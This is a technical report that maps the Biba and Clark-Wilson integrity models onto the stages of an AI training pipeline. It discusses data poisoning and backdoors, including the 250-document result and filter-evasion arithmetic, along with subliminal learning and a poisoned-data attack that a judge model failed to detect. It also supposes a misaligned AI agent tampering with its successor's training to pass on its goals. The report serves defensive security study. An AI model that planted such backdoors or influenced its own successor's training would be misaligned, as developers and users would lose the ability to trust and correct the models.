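# Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models applied to machine learning training pipelines

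## What a training pipeline contains and what tampering with it means

The Biba and Clark-Wilson models are formal computer security models of integrity, the property that people and programs have changed data and code only in authorized and proper ways. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model ranks programs and data by trustworthiness. In its best-known version, a program may neither read data ranked below it nor write to data ranked above it, so unreliable material cannot flow into reliable material. This reverses the older Bell-LaPadula rules, which keep secrets from reaching people without clearance. David Clark and David Wilson's model, from their 1987 comparison of commercial and military security, allows staff to change important records only through procedures that someone has examined and certified. It also requires separation of duty, which means dividing a task so that no one can complete it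 alone.

A training pipeline is the whole process that produces an AI model. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, this process has many more contributors than a 1980s accounts department had. Strangers write the web pages used for training, engineers and AI agents write the code, and paid raters judge the model's answers. Before the web existed, Biba and Clark and Wilson asked who may change what on ordinary computers, and by which procedure. The same question applies to training pipelines.

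### From web crawl to release

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets those numbers.

A training pipeline starts by collecting text. Programs called crawlers download public web pages and code repositories, and the developer adds material it buys or licenses. RAND, a US policy research institute, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers have less exclusive control over such data than over the rest of their systems. Filters then discard duplicates, spam and unwanted content. Some filters are simple rules, and others are small models that score each document. A configuration file called the data mixture sets each source's share of the training text.

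In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state needed to resume training. Engineers restart from checkpoints after crashes, sometimes with a changed setting.

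Pre-training yields a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments of which answer is better, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Staff then evaluate the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and managers decide whether to release it. The released model's outputs and users' reactions to them may become training data for its successor.

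Developers try out most changes in small experiments first. A production run is a run whose output may reach users or help train a model that does. Promotion moves code, data or a checkpoint from experimental use into a production run after set checks.

Companies seldom publish who has write access to each part of their training pipelines, so the right-hand column below gives the usual division of work. Any one developer will differ from it in some way.

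| Stage | What someone could alter | Who can usually alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and purchase | Web pages, public code, bought datasets, the list of sources | Anyone who publishes online; data vendors; the data team |
| Filtering and mixing | Filter code and thresholds, the scoring models behind them, the mixture file | Data engineers and the AI coding agents they use |
| Pre-training | Training code, configuration, optimizer state, checkpoints | Pre-training engineers; cluster administrators |
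| Fine-tuning | Example conversations, instructions to labellers | Researchers; contractors; models that generate examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, grading code, the reward model and its training data | Researchers; human raters; users, where the developer trains on their feedback |
| Evaluation | Test questions, scoring scripts, recorded results, pass marks | Evaluation staff; the managers who approve release |
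| Release | The checkpoint on the servers, the standing instructions that accompany it, the serving code | Deployment engineers; executives with power to override |

The length of this chain favours an attacker. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) surveys trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. According to the survey, an attacker who wants to breach integrity need only change one step of training, even by one bit, and sealing off the training step leaves the data preparation before it uncontrolled and the finished model open to later editing. A one-bit change breaches integrity by definition, but it will rarely give an attacker a model that behaves as he wants. The uncontrolled data preparation matters more, because even a perfectly protected training program will train on poisoned text.

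Ordinary software also has long supply chains, but a malicious change to it is a line of code that a reviewer or scanning tool might catch. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper addressed to the US government, points out that a model learns its behaviour from patterns in data. After a model has been trained on a poisoned example, there is no corresponding line of code to find.

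### Why stopping theft does not stop tampering

Security engineers divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For an AI developer, confidentiality means outsiders cannot obtain the weights, the training data or users' conversations. Availability means the chips and services run when people need them. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as an AI system being free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behavior.

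A subject is an active process acting for a person or an agent, such as a training job that an engineer has launched. An object is a passive item that the subject reads or changes, such as a dataset or a checkpoint. Access control is the mechanism that decides which actions each subject may perform on each object. It can be pictured as a grid with subjects down the side, objects along the top, and "read", "write", both or neither in each cell. Preventing tampering mostly means controlling writes, whereas preventing theft depends mostly on controlling reads and what may leave the organization afterwards.

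Suppose a developer has done everything possible to prevent theft of its model weights. They sit on an isolated cluster from which nobody can download them, and the outbound connection is too slow to carry files of that size. An engineer on the data team has no access to the weights, but she maintains the mixture file.

If a source holds N tokens (words or parts of words), the whole run uses T tokens, and the file assigns the source a share w of the training text, then training passes over each document in that source about wT/N times. In a hypothetical run of 10 trillion tokens, an obscure source of 50 million tokens with a share of 0.0005% is covered once. If the engineer raises the share to 0.01%, the run covers each document twenty times, though the source still makes up only a ten-thousandth of the training text. She may have planted some of those documents herself. The theft controls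 don't detect the edit because nothing leaves the cluster, and the access-control system permits it because editing that file is her job.

That is why the definition of integrity needs the word "proper" as well as "authorized". A permissions table can show that the engineer was allowed to write to the file, but not whether this edit was good.

Vetting staff and isolating networks help prevent both theft and tampering. Banerjee and Aarne also note that keeping data filters secret makes it harder for an attacker to write poisoned data that will get through them. But an attacker could steal a copy of the weights without changing the original, or corrupt a model without stealing it.

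### Sabotage, subversion and who might attempt them

Banerjee and Aarne split attacks on integrity into two kinds. Sabotage makes a model worse: less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model itself work for the attacker. They list subversion's forms in rising order of concern:

- Systematic ideological bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions.
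- Backdoors, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a code phrase or signs that it is working in a government codebase. Ordinary testing may never supply the trigger.
- Secret loyalties, where a model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger.

They regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect because benchmark scores fall. That seems right when scores drop suddenly in a run whose earlier performance engineers have logged. It seems less clear when someone has made a run slightly worse from the start, because engineers can't compare it with an untampered version, only with forecasts from smaller runs.

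The main method for either kind of attack, on their account, is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning pre-training data requires no access to the company, and experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough, but the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering. Poisoning the data for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first and tailor the material to get past them. But if a developer trains on user feedback, outsiders can also poison that data by prompting the model to give bad answers and rating them highly.

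They worry less about direct edits to weights, because setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern and adding random noise causes a jump in error that stands out against the saved checkpoints. They do worry about a model swap, in which someone replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. They think someone could plausibly plant bugs in the training infrastructure to slow development, but they treat this as outside their scope. Biba and Clark and Wilson would have included such bugs, since a training program needs protection as much as a dataset does.

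Of the four groups of potential culprits that Banerjee and Aarne name, nation-states are the most likely because they have the money, the skill and a record of similar operations. Terrorist organizations might try, probably by crudely poisoning public data, but are less likely to succeed. Insiders may be recruits of a foreign service, ideologues or people with a grievance, and they include executives. A chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to himself could often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure the reviewers. His instructions might even count as formally authorized, which is why the word "secret" matters in the paper's definition of integrity.

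The fourth group is misaligned AI agents, systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Such an agent might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals. Banerjee and Aarne expect agents to have the necessary capabilities in the near future. They note that developers already use models to write code and hope to automate AI research itself, which would give such an agent the opportunity.

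The list omits financially motivated criminals because tampering pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. It is still not exhaustive, since the paper's leading example of a real attack involves a lone security researcher who fits none of the four groups. He planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training.

### RAND's security levels and the gap they leave

Since 2024, developers have had a common scale for protecting models against theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and defined five corresponding security levels. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, explains that a system at level 1 can fend off amateurs, level 3 concerns criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a system that is a nation-state's priority target.

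RAND confined the study to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledged that integrity matters but did not cover it, and it left training-data poisoning off the list of 38 because poisoning is unlikely to be part of a theft. It focused on weights partly because training data, much of it public, is harder to secure. That is a sensible reason to leave training data out of a study of theft, but it is a reason to include it in a study of tampering, because outsiders can most easily get in through the material a developer controls least. RAND's newer framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels of protection for research know-how and again focuses on disclosure.

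Banerjee and Aarne claim that no framework for integrity maps the threats, defines security levels or gives concrete defensive guidance. The claim about guidance is too strong. In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already told designers to model the effects of integrity attacks, although it excluded reinforcement learning and said it was not trying to grade systems. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, listed risks and controls from data acquisition to deployment in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025).

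The most direct counterexample is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for level 5, RAND's top level. It lists integrity as an objective beside confidentiality and availability, includes the inputs that an attacker could poison among the assets to protect, and specifies controls such as screening for outside data. But the draft covers only that level, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and does not yet include any specific to misaligned AI. So Banerjee and Aarne are right about the graded scale. A developer can use RAND's levels to rate its defences against theft, but none of these documents provides comparable levels for tampering.

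### Earlier applications of the two models

A literature search found no paper that applies either Biba or Clark-Wilson to training AI models, though some work comes close. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies other classical security principles, including complete mediation, the rule that a system must check every access. It also warns that a defender who cannot verify the integrity of training data is exposed to poisoning. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites separation of duty and Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions (changes made only through procedures that keep the data valid) as background for a protocol that governs transactions by people and AI agents, not model training.

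*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) is the closest in form to Biba's approach. It gives each data item x a label ℓ(x), the set of users who may see it, so the data open to every member of a group U are the items for which U ⊆ ℓ(x). These labels are meant to stop a model from leaking one user's documents to another. Biba's approach would need labels that record how far to trust each item instead.

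From here on, the mappings between the two models' rules and the parts of a training pipeline are therefore original to this report unless a source is cited.

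## Biba's integrity levels, and the problem of training on web data

Biba devised labels of that kind at MITRE, a non-profit research company, during a US Air Force project to build a secure version of the Multics operating system. His report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) defines a subsystem as having integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever that code may be. Someone outside the computer must first establish that the subsystem behaves properly. Biba's rules then stop other programs from corrupting it.

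Biba sorted threats by where they start and how they reach their target. A direct threat is an improper write, such as one program altering another's database. An indirect threat works through something the victim uses, as when an attacker leaves false data or a bad subroutine where a trusted program will pick it up. Biba compared the two to a knife attack and poison in somebody's food. Poisoned web pages are indirect threats. Threats can also come from within, when the trusted program is itself faulty or malicious. Biba left these to program verification, which means proving that code meets its specification.

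### Levels and kinds of access

Subjects in Biba's model can do three things. A subject observes an object when the object's contents affect the subject's later state. It modifies an object when it changes what a later observer would find. It invokes another subject when it requests an action from that subject. Biba treated invocation as a special case of modification because the request changes the receiving subject's state. Running a program counts as observing it because the processor has to read the instructions.

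Training fits this definition of observation closely. Each batch of text changes the weights, and a different batch would have changed them differently.

A function il gives every subject and object an integrity level, which consists of a class c and a set K of compartments. Biba reused the military names for the classes. In this scheme, information is top secret if its unauthorized modification could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Compartments mark areas of work, such as logistics or budgeting. One level is at or below another, written (c, K) ≤ (c′, K′), when c ≤ c′ and K ⊆ K′. Some levels are not comparable, such as those of a logistics file and a budget file of the same class.

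The existing secrecy labels could not also protect integrity, because a single label cannot set separate limits on who may read data and who may change it. The MITRE report gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so nearly everyone should have read access, but hardly anyone should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

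An object's integrity level depends on how much damage sabotaging it would do. A person's level depends on how far the organization trusts them, and a program runs within its user's range, at the lowest level that lets it do its task.

### The strict policy and its theorem

Biba proposed several policies. The one he recommended, strict integrity, has three axioms:

- No read down: if s observes o, then il(s) ≤ il(o). A subject may read only material at least as trustworthy as itself.
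- No write up: if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s). A subject may change only objects at or below its own level.
- No invoking upward: if s₁ invokes s₂, then il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁). A subject may not get a more privileged one to act for it.

As Millen (2011), in *Biba Model*, notes, this is the policy that people now mean by "the Biba integrity policy".

The axioms guarantee that information never flows from a lower level to a higher one. Suppose information travels from object o₁ to object oₙ₊₁ through subjects s₁, …, sₙ, where each sᵢ observes oᵢ and then modifies oᵢ₊₁. Then, by the theorem, il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

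The proof applies two rules to each link. No write up gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ), and no read down gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Together they give il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ). Because ≤ is transitive, the level cannot rise over a chain of any length. Biba's definition of a path leaves out invocation, but the third axiom likewise allows requests to pass only to an equal or lower level.

The proof needs both of the first two axioms. If subjects may read down, a single high-ranking program can copy bad data into a high-ranking file. The result also depends on how well people assign the levels. Biba warned that the policy does little against accidents, because a buggy program with enough privileges can still write nonsense.

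### Four levels for a training pipeline

A simple assignment for a frontier developer uses four classes.

| Level | Objects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Production checkpoints, reward models | Production training jobs, the release service |
| 2 | Reviewed code, curated data, the mixture file | Data-preparation jobs, engineers making reviewed changes |
| 1 | Experimental branches, trial datasets, small test models | Research jobs and notebooks |
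| 0 | Web crawl, public code, user ratings | Crawlers, and in effect anyone who publishes online |

Web text belongs at the lowest integrity level because the developer does not know who wrote it or who has changed it since. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60. In this split-view attack, the content behind a web address changes between the day the dataset's makers inspect it and the day a developer downloads it. An integrity label must therefore apply to the exact bytes that somebody checked rather than to their web address.

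Compartments could separate pre-training data from evaluation, so that a data engineer cleared for level 2 could not alter the test questions. But a job may hold only the compartments common to everything it reads, so a job that reads from both compartments would hold none and could write only to objects that also have none. This section leaves compartments out because the four classes are enough to show the main difficulty.

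No write up stops several kinds of tampering without any help from the other axioms:

| Attempt | Subject → object | No write up |
|---|---|---|
| A research job replaces a production checkpoint with a model trained elsewhere | 1 → 3 | Blocks |
| A researcher adjusts the reward model from a notebook | 1 → 3 | Blocks |
| A hijacked crawler rewrites the filter code | 0 → 2 | Blocks |
| A data engineer raises an obscure source's share in the mixture file | 2 → 2 | Allows |
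| An administrator with level-3 access swaps a checkpoint | 3 → 3 | Allows |
| A stranger publishes poisoned web pages | 0 → 0 | Allows |

The invocation rule blocks some indirect ways for low-integrity subjects to affect higher-integrity ones. For example, a notebook at level 1 cannot call the release service to deploy a model. Biba also pointed out that a call that returns an answer needs permission in both directions, so the two subjects must have the same level. A production reinforcement-learning job therefore cannot call an experimental grading script to get a score. This would annoy researchers, but it would also keep an unreviewed grader from influencing a production model.

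In each attempt the rule allows, the subject acts at its own level. The engineer who edits the mixture file needs no higher privilege, and she may not have read anything untrustworthy. *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on Biba, contrasts integrity with secrecy: a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can write bad information without reading any. Any integrity policy therefore requires some trust in its subjects, which the developer has to justify by other means.

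### One pre-training job under each policy

The stranger's web pages are a different matter, because they do harm only when a more privileged subject reads them. Take a pre-training job P that starts at level 3. It loads reviewed training code from level 2, reads web text from level 0 and saves a production checkpoint at level 3. Biba's policies treat it as follows:

| Policy | P reads web text | P saves the checkpoint |
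|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Forbidden | Allowed, but P has had nothing to train on |
| Low-water mark for subjects | Allowed; P drops to 0 | Forbidden |
| Low-water mark for objects | Allowed; P drops to 0 | Allowed; the checkpoint drops to 0 |
| Ring policy | Allowed; P stays at 3 | Allowed; the checkpoint stays at 3 |

Under strict integrity, no level lets P both read the web text and write the checkpoint, because reading requires il(P) ≤ 0 and writing requires il(P) ≥ 3. Splitting the work among several jobs does not help either, since the theorem covers chains of any length.

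Strict integrity also restricts inputs that don't come from the web. A level-3 job may not run level-2 code or read level-2 data, so a production checkpoint can come only from inputs already at level 3. Someone would have to raise the label of any lower-level input before the run, but the axioms provide no way to do this, an omission that Clark and Wilson later criticised.

The low-water-mark policy lets a subject read anything, but lowers the subject's level to that of the object if the object's is lower. After s observes o, its new level is il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)). P falls to level 2 when it loads its code and to 0 when it reads its first batch of web text. It then can't save the checkpoint, because that would require 3 ≤ 0. The theorem still holds, because a subject never ranks above anything it has read. But Biba disliked the policy's practical effects. A subject can lose write access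 to files it needs, and it cannot recover unless someone restarts it. Restarting P wouldn't help, because it would fall again when it read web text. An AI coding agent that opened a web page would fall in the same way.

Under the version for objects, the write succeeds and the object's level drops: il′(o) = min(il(s), il(o)). The policy does not stop anyone from overwriting the production checkpoint. The label shows only that a low-integrity subject has written to it. Biba expected careless use to reduce everything to the lowest level and thought the policy poorly suited to a computer system.

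The ring policy keeps Biba's limits on writing and invoking but drops the limit on reading. Any developer that trains production models on web text and restricts who may write the checkpoints in effect follows this policy, as did some operating systems that relaxed Biba's rules. A research job still cannot overwrite the checkpoint, but a job must now validate whatever it reads. According to Purdue University, the subject must be trusted to process inputs of any quality correctly and still produce output worthy of its own level. An accounting program that rejects malformed entries might earn that trust, but a training job adjusts the weights to predict false or malicious text rather than rejecting it.

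Biba preferred strict integrity because it gave the most protection practical and was easy to understand and verify. He conceded that some organizations would find it too cumbersome and offered the ring policy as the alternative. A developer that trains on web data is clearly such an organization.

### The corruption level as a record of lineage

For relatively benign settings, Biba also proposed a scheme that forbids nothing. Each subject and object carries a "current corruption level", cl, alongside its integrity level. When a subject s observes an object o, cl(s) becomes min(cl(s), cl(o)). When s modifies o, cl(o) becomes min(cl(s), cl(o)). An object's cl is then the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it.

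If every corruption level starts equal to the integrity level, P starts at 3. It drops to 2 when it loads the training code, stays at 2 while it reads a curated set of books, and drops to 0 when it reads the first web page. The checkpoint gets min(0, 3) = 0. A fine-tuning job that reads the checkpoint drops to 0, and so does the assistant model it writes. If the developer builds its reward model from the same pre-trained weights, the reward model's corruption level is also 0.

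A developer that trains on web text would calculate a corruption level of zero for nearly every model it owns, which tells it very little. The record needed to calculate that level is more useful. Biba noted in passing that a trace of the data accesses used to change an object could refine the value. To keep such a trace, the developer can give each item x a set L(x) that at first contains only x. When a subject s observes an object o, L(s) gains everything in L(o). When s modifies o, L(o) gains everything in L(s). L(o) is then the object's lineage, and the corruption level summarizes it in one number, the minimum of il(x) over all x in L(o).

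A developer who learns that someone planted text in a code repository can search for every model whose lineage includes that repository. If the system also logs what the training job had read when it saved each checkpoint, engineers can restart from the last checkpoint saved before the job reached the planted text. Banerjee and Aarne recommend records that would supply the lineage entries: a stable source address and a timestamp for each piece of pre-training data, and a log of every filter and transformation that staff applied to it.

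Lineage shows what could have influenced a model, but not what did. As Biba said of his audit policy, lineage reveals a breach of integrity only after it happens and does not prevent it.

A distinction from the Purdue University lecture helps explain why the policies gave such awkward answers. An object's level can stand for its importance, which stays fixed, or for the quality of the information in it, which can change. The quality should be at least as high as the importance. A production checkpoint has importance 3 and, by Biba's calculation, quality 0. Strict integrity uses one number for both and so forbids the run. A developer can instead keep two labels, a fixed one that controls who may write to the checkpoint, as in the ring policy, and the corruption level, which, with its lineage, records what went into the checkpoint. The developer then has to use filtering and testing to make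 up for the difference between importance 3 and quality 0.

### Whether a filter can raise a label

If filters removed poison reliably, a developer could mark filtered web text as level 2. The nearest published precedent for such relabeling comes from privacy research. In *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, a model inherits the restrictions on all its training data unless training is differentially private. Roughly, this means that replacing one user's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. If ε is small enough, the operator may lift the restrictions.

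The same bound limits how far one contributor can steer a model, but it doesn't justify raising an integrity label when an attacker can pose as many contributors. For k contributors, the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1 and an attacker who posts under 250 names, that is e^250, or more than 10^108, which is too large to limit the attacker in practice. Ordinary data filters lack even this kind of guarantee. Whether they can justify a higher label depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs to get past them.

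Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the main experiment on this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

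Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model on the standard amount of text and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

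Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In the first, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter open model from a halfway checkpoint and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on and hardly at all on their share of the data, although each example was less effective when many were packed into one batch. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

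The study's limits matter for integrity labels. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Nobody knows whether a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code only for certain customers, would need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive fine-tuning, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

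Later work suggests that fine-tuning can remove much of the effect of poison that has no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters whose training data included planted public comments favouring one entity over another. When the planted text made up 0.1% of tokens, the smallest model preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. This is weaker evidence about backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning conversations would seldom contain the trigger and so would do little to remove the model's response to it.

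General damage also follows a different rule from backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one with a fraction ε of its tokens corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, was roughly Cε^a. Because the loss of quality depends on the poisoned share, a fixed number of bad documents should matter less as the dataset grows. They found that a and C change with model size and training time, which makes extrapolation to frontier models risky. Still, the two results together suggest that an attacker needs a great deal of text to make a large model generally worse but may need very little to plant a simple backdoor, and that a backdoor planted with so little text would not show up in overall quality scores.

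Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document figure to estimate how good a filter would have to be. If k poisoned documents must survive and the filter catches a share t of them, the attacker has to plant

n = k / (1 − t).

They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, must get past the filter. If the filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker must plant 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the data. If it catches 99%, 29 million are enough. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise these totals to 420 million and 42 million. At either document length, the attacker needs 250,000 documents against the better filter and 25,000 against the worse one.

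Percentages make poisoning look easier than it is, because the attacker has to pay for individual documents. Getting 250,000 of them into a crawl takes substantial work, but it may not be expensive. Poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 items, costs $60, and 250,000 items at that price would cost less than $400. This is only a rough guide, since an attacker would buy the cheapest web addresses first and a list of images is not a text crawl. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which many people would consider a curated source.

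The calculation rests on several assumptions, and they don't all favour the same side:

- The count stays constant at frontier scale. The imagined model is nearly 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues tested.
- The filter never removes good text. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens, and a reviewer going through the rejects would find about one poisoned token in 3,500.
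- The filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker who finds a style of writing that the filter always misses needs only the original 250.
- Every document that passes the filter reaches the model. In practice the crawler may never visit some pages, and the removal of duplicates may discard documents that look too much alike.

The first and last of these may overstate how easy the attack is, and the other two overstate how well the filter works. I would give the third the most weight, because a determined attacker will test documents against any filters he can obtain or imitate.

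A filter's accuracy is a rate, but the danger depends on how many poisoned documents remain. To label filtered web text level 2, a developer would have to claim that this number is below some small limit. If an attacker plants N documents and the filter removes a fraction t of them, about N(1 − t) remain. The attacker chooses N, and a large enough N defeats the filter however good it is. The developer can support the claim only by also limiting N, for example by capping how much text it takes from any one domain or by accepting only sources whose authors it can identify. Such limits, like Biba's labels, concern who could have written the text.

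Many filters are themselves models trained on web text, so their corruption level is also 0. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which someone poisons the filter's training data so that the filter lets through poison meant for the main model. Using such a filter to promote web text to level 2 would mean relying on one level-0 object to raise the level of another. Filtering is still worth doing, since an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poison has to plant a thousand times as much to get the same amount through. But filtered web text should stay at corruption level 0, with the filter's name and version added to its lineage.

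### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that another model has produced. Under Biba's calculation, the dataset's corruption level can be no higher than the generating model's, because the process that generates the text observes the model's weights and then writes the dataset. If the model learned from web text, its output is also level 0, even if the text looks clean and the developer knows exactly where it came from.

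*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training data may be unsafe even when it looks clean. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate number sequences. A "student" model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The same method could pass on misaligned behaviour. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026, and Nature Asia notes in its summary that the traits were simple and the mechanism remains unclear.

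*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In experiments on open models, the effect rose and then fell as larger add-ons were used, and it vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards when the instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, the figure was about 13%.

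This makes subliminal learning less of a concern for pre-training, which updates all the weights, but it remains a concern for fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models when they used the company's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues could not examine that case because OpenAI does not publish how the service works. Evaluators can also easily miss a trait that appears only under particular instructions.

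Subliminal learning is one reason to inherit the label, and Banerjee and Aarne describe another attack, Phantom Transfer, that provides a second. A model acting as judge failed to pick out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. If inspection can fail under those conditions, a developer should not raise a synthetic dataset's label merely because reviewers found nothing wrong with it.

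Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample and taking special care with data from the model being trained. Developers can use lineage to identify these cases by checking whether the generating model and the model in training descend from the same pre-trained checkpoint. The corruption level cannot distinguish them because it is 0 for nearly everything. Lineage also tracks indirect sources. If a poisoned repository was used to train one model, and that model generated training examples for its successor, the repository appears in the successor's lineage even though the successor was not trained on it directly.

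## What can and cannot be certified about data filters, training code and weights

In Clark and Wilson's model, a computer can enforce who runs which procedure on which data, but a person must first certify that the procedure is proper. Clark and Wilson call data constrained if only certified procedures may change it, and unconstrained if it lies outside the integrity rules, as raw input does. Three of their certification rules, numbered C1 to C5, are especially hard to apply to training. An AI developer would apply rule C5 to its data filters, since it requires any procedure that takes in unconstrained data to turn every possible input into valid constrained data or reject it. The developer would apply rule C2 to its training code. This rule requires a transformation procedure, a certified program with permission to change constrained data, to leave valid data valid. Rule C1, which the developer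 would apply to its checkpoints, requires an integrity verification procedure to establish that the constrained data are valid when it runs.

Biba avoided most of this work by leaving faults inside a trusted program to program verification. According to the MITRE report, this was because a system that controls access to whole files cannot control what a permitted program does inside a file, so someone has to examine the program beforehand. A training job needs permission to overwrite the weights, so access control allows bad updates as well as good ones.

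Biba also pointed out that an examination showing that a program touches only certain named files is no longer valid if users can rename files. Similarly, a reviewer who certifies a script that trains on a dataset called "mixture-v3" has established very little if a colleague can store different text under that name. The certificate has to identify exact bytes, as an integrity label on web data must.

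### Filters and the demand to handle every input

C5 is realistic for a date field on a form. A programmer can define the acceptable strings, write code that rejects all others, and show by reasoning that nothing else gets through. The same is true for parts of a data pipeline. A developer can certify code that rejects malformed files, exact duplicates, documents above a set length or text from outside an approved list of sources, because a program can check each of these conditions exactly.

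Nobody has a comparable definition of "contains no poison", and being free of poison may not be a property of single documents. A backdoor takes a certain number of poisoned documents, so whether one of them does harm depends on how many others get through. A filter that judges documents one at a time cannot account for this. Harm can also depend on which model trains on the text, as in subliminal learning.

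For a statistical filter, a developer can certify only an error rate on a stated test set. Suppose testers give the filter 3,000 poisoned documents and it catches them all. If it missed one in a thousand, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand.

That confidence covers only documents drawn in the same way as the test set. C5 applies to every possible input, and here an attacker chooses the inputs and how many there are.

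A filter that rejected everything would satisfy C5 but leave nothing to train on. It is more useful to certify the exact checks under C5 and record the statistical filter as a processing step, with its version, test set and measured error rate. The filtered text then remains unconstrained data in the Clark-Wilson model, so C5 applies to the training job that takes it in. The job would have to produce valid weights from any possible text, and a reviewer could not certify this without knowing what makes weights valid.

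### What "valid" could mean for weights

There is no agreed test for whether weights are valid, as there is for a bank's accounts. The accounts are valid if yesterday's balance, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, equals today's, and anyone with the records can check the sum.

In its simplest form, a training step is

W₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ),

where Wₜ is the weights after t steps, L is the average error on the current batch of examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A reviewer can check that the code calculates this. But a program with a full proof of correctness will calculate it just as faithfully on a poisoned batch. The security researcher who got his text into DeepSeek's training data did not need to change a line of DeepSeek's code.

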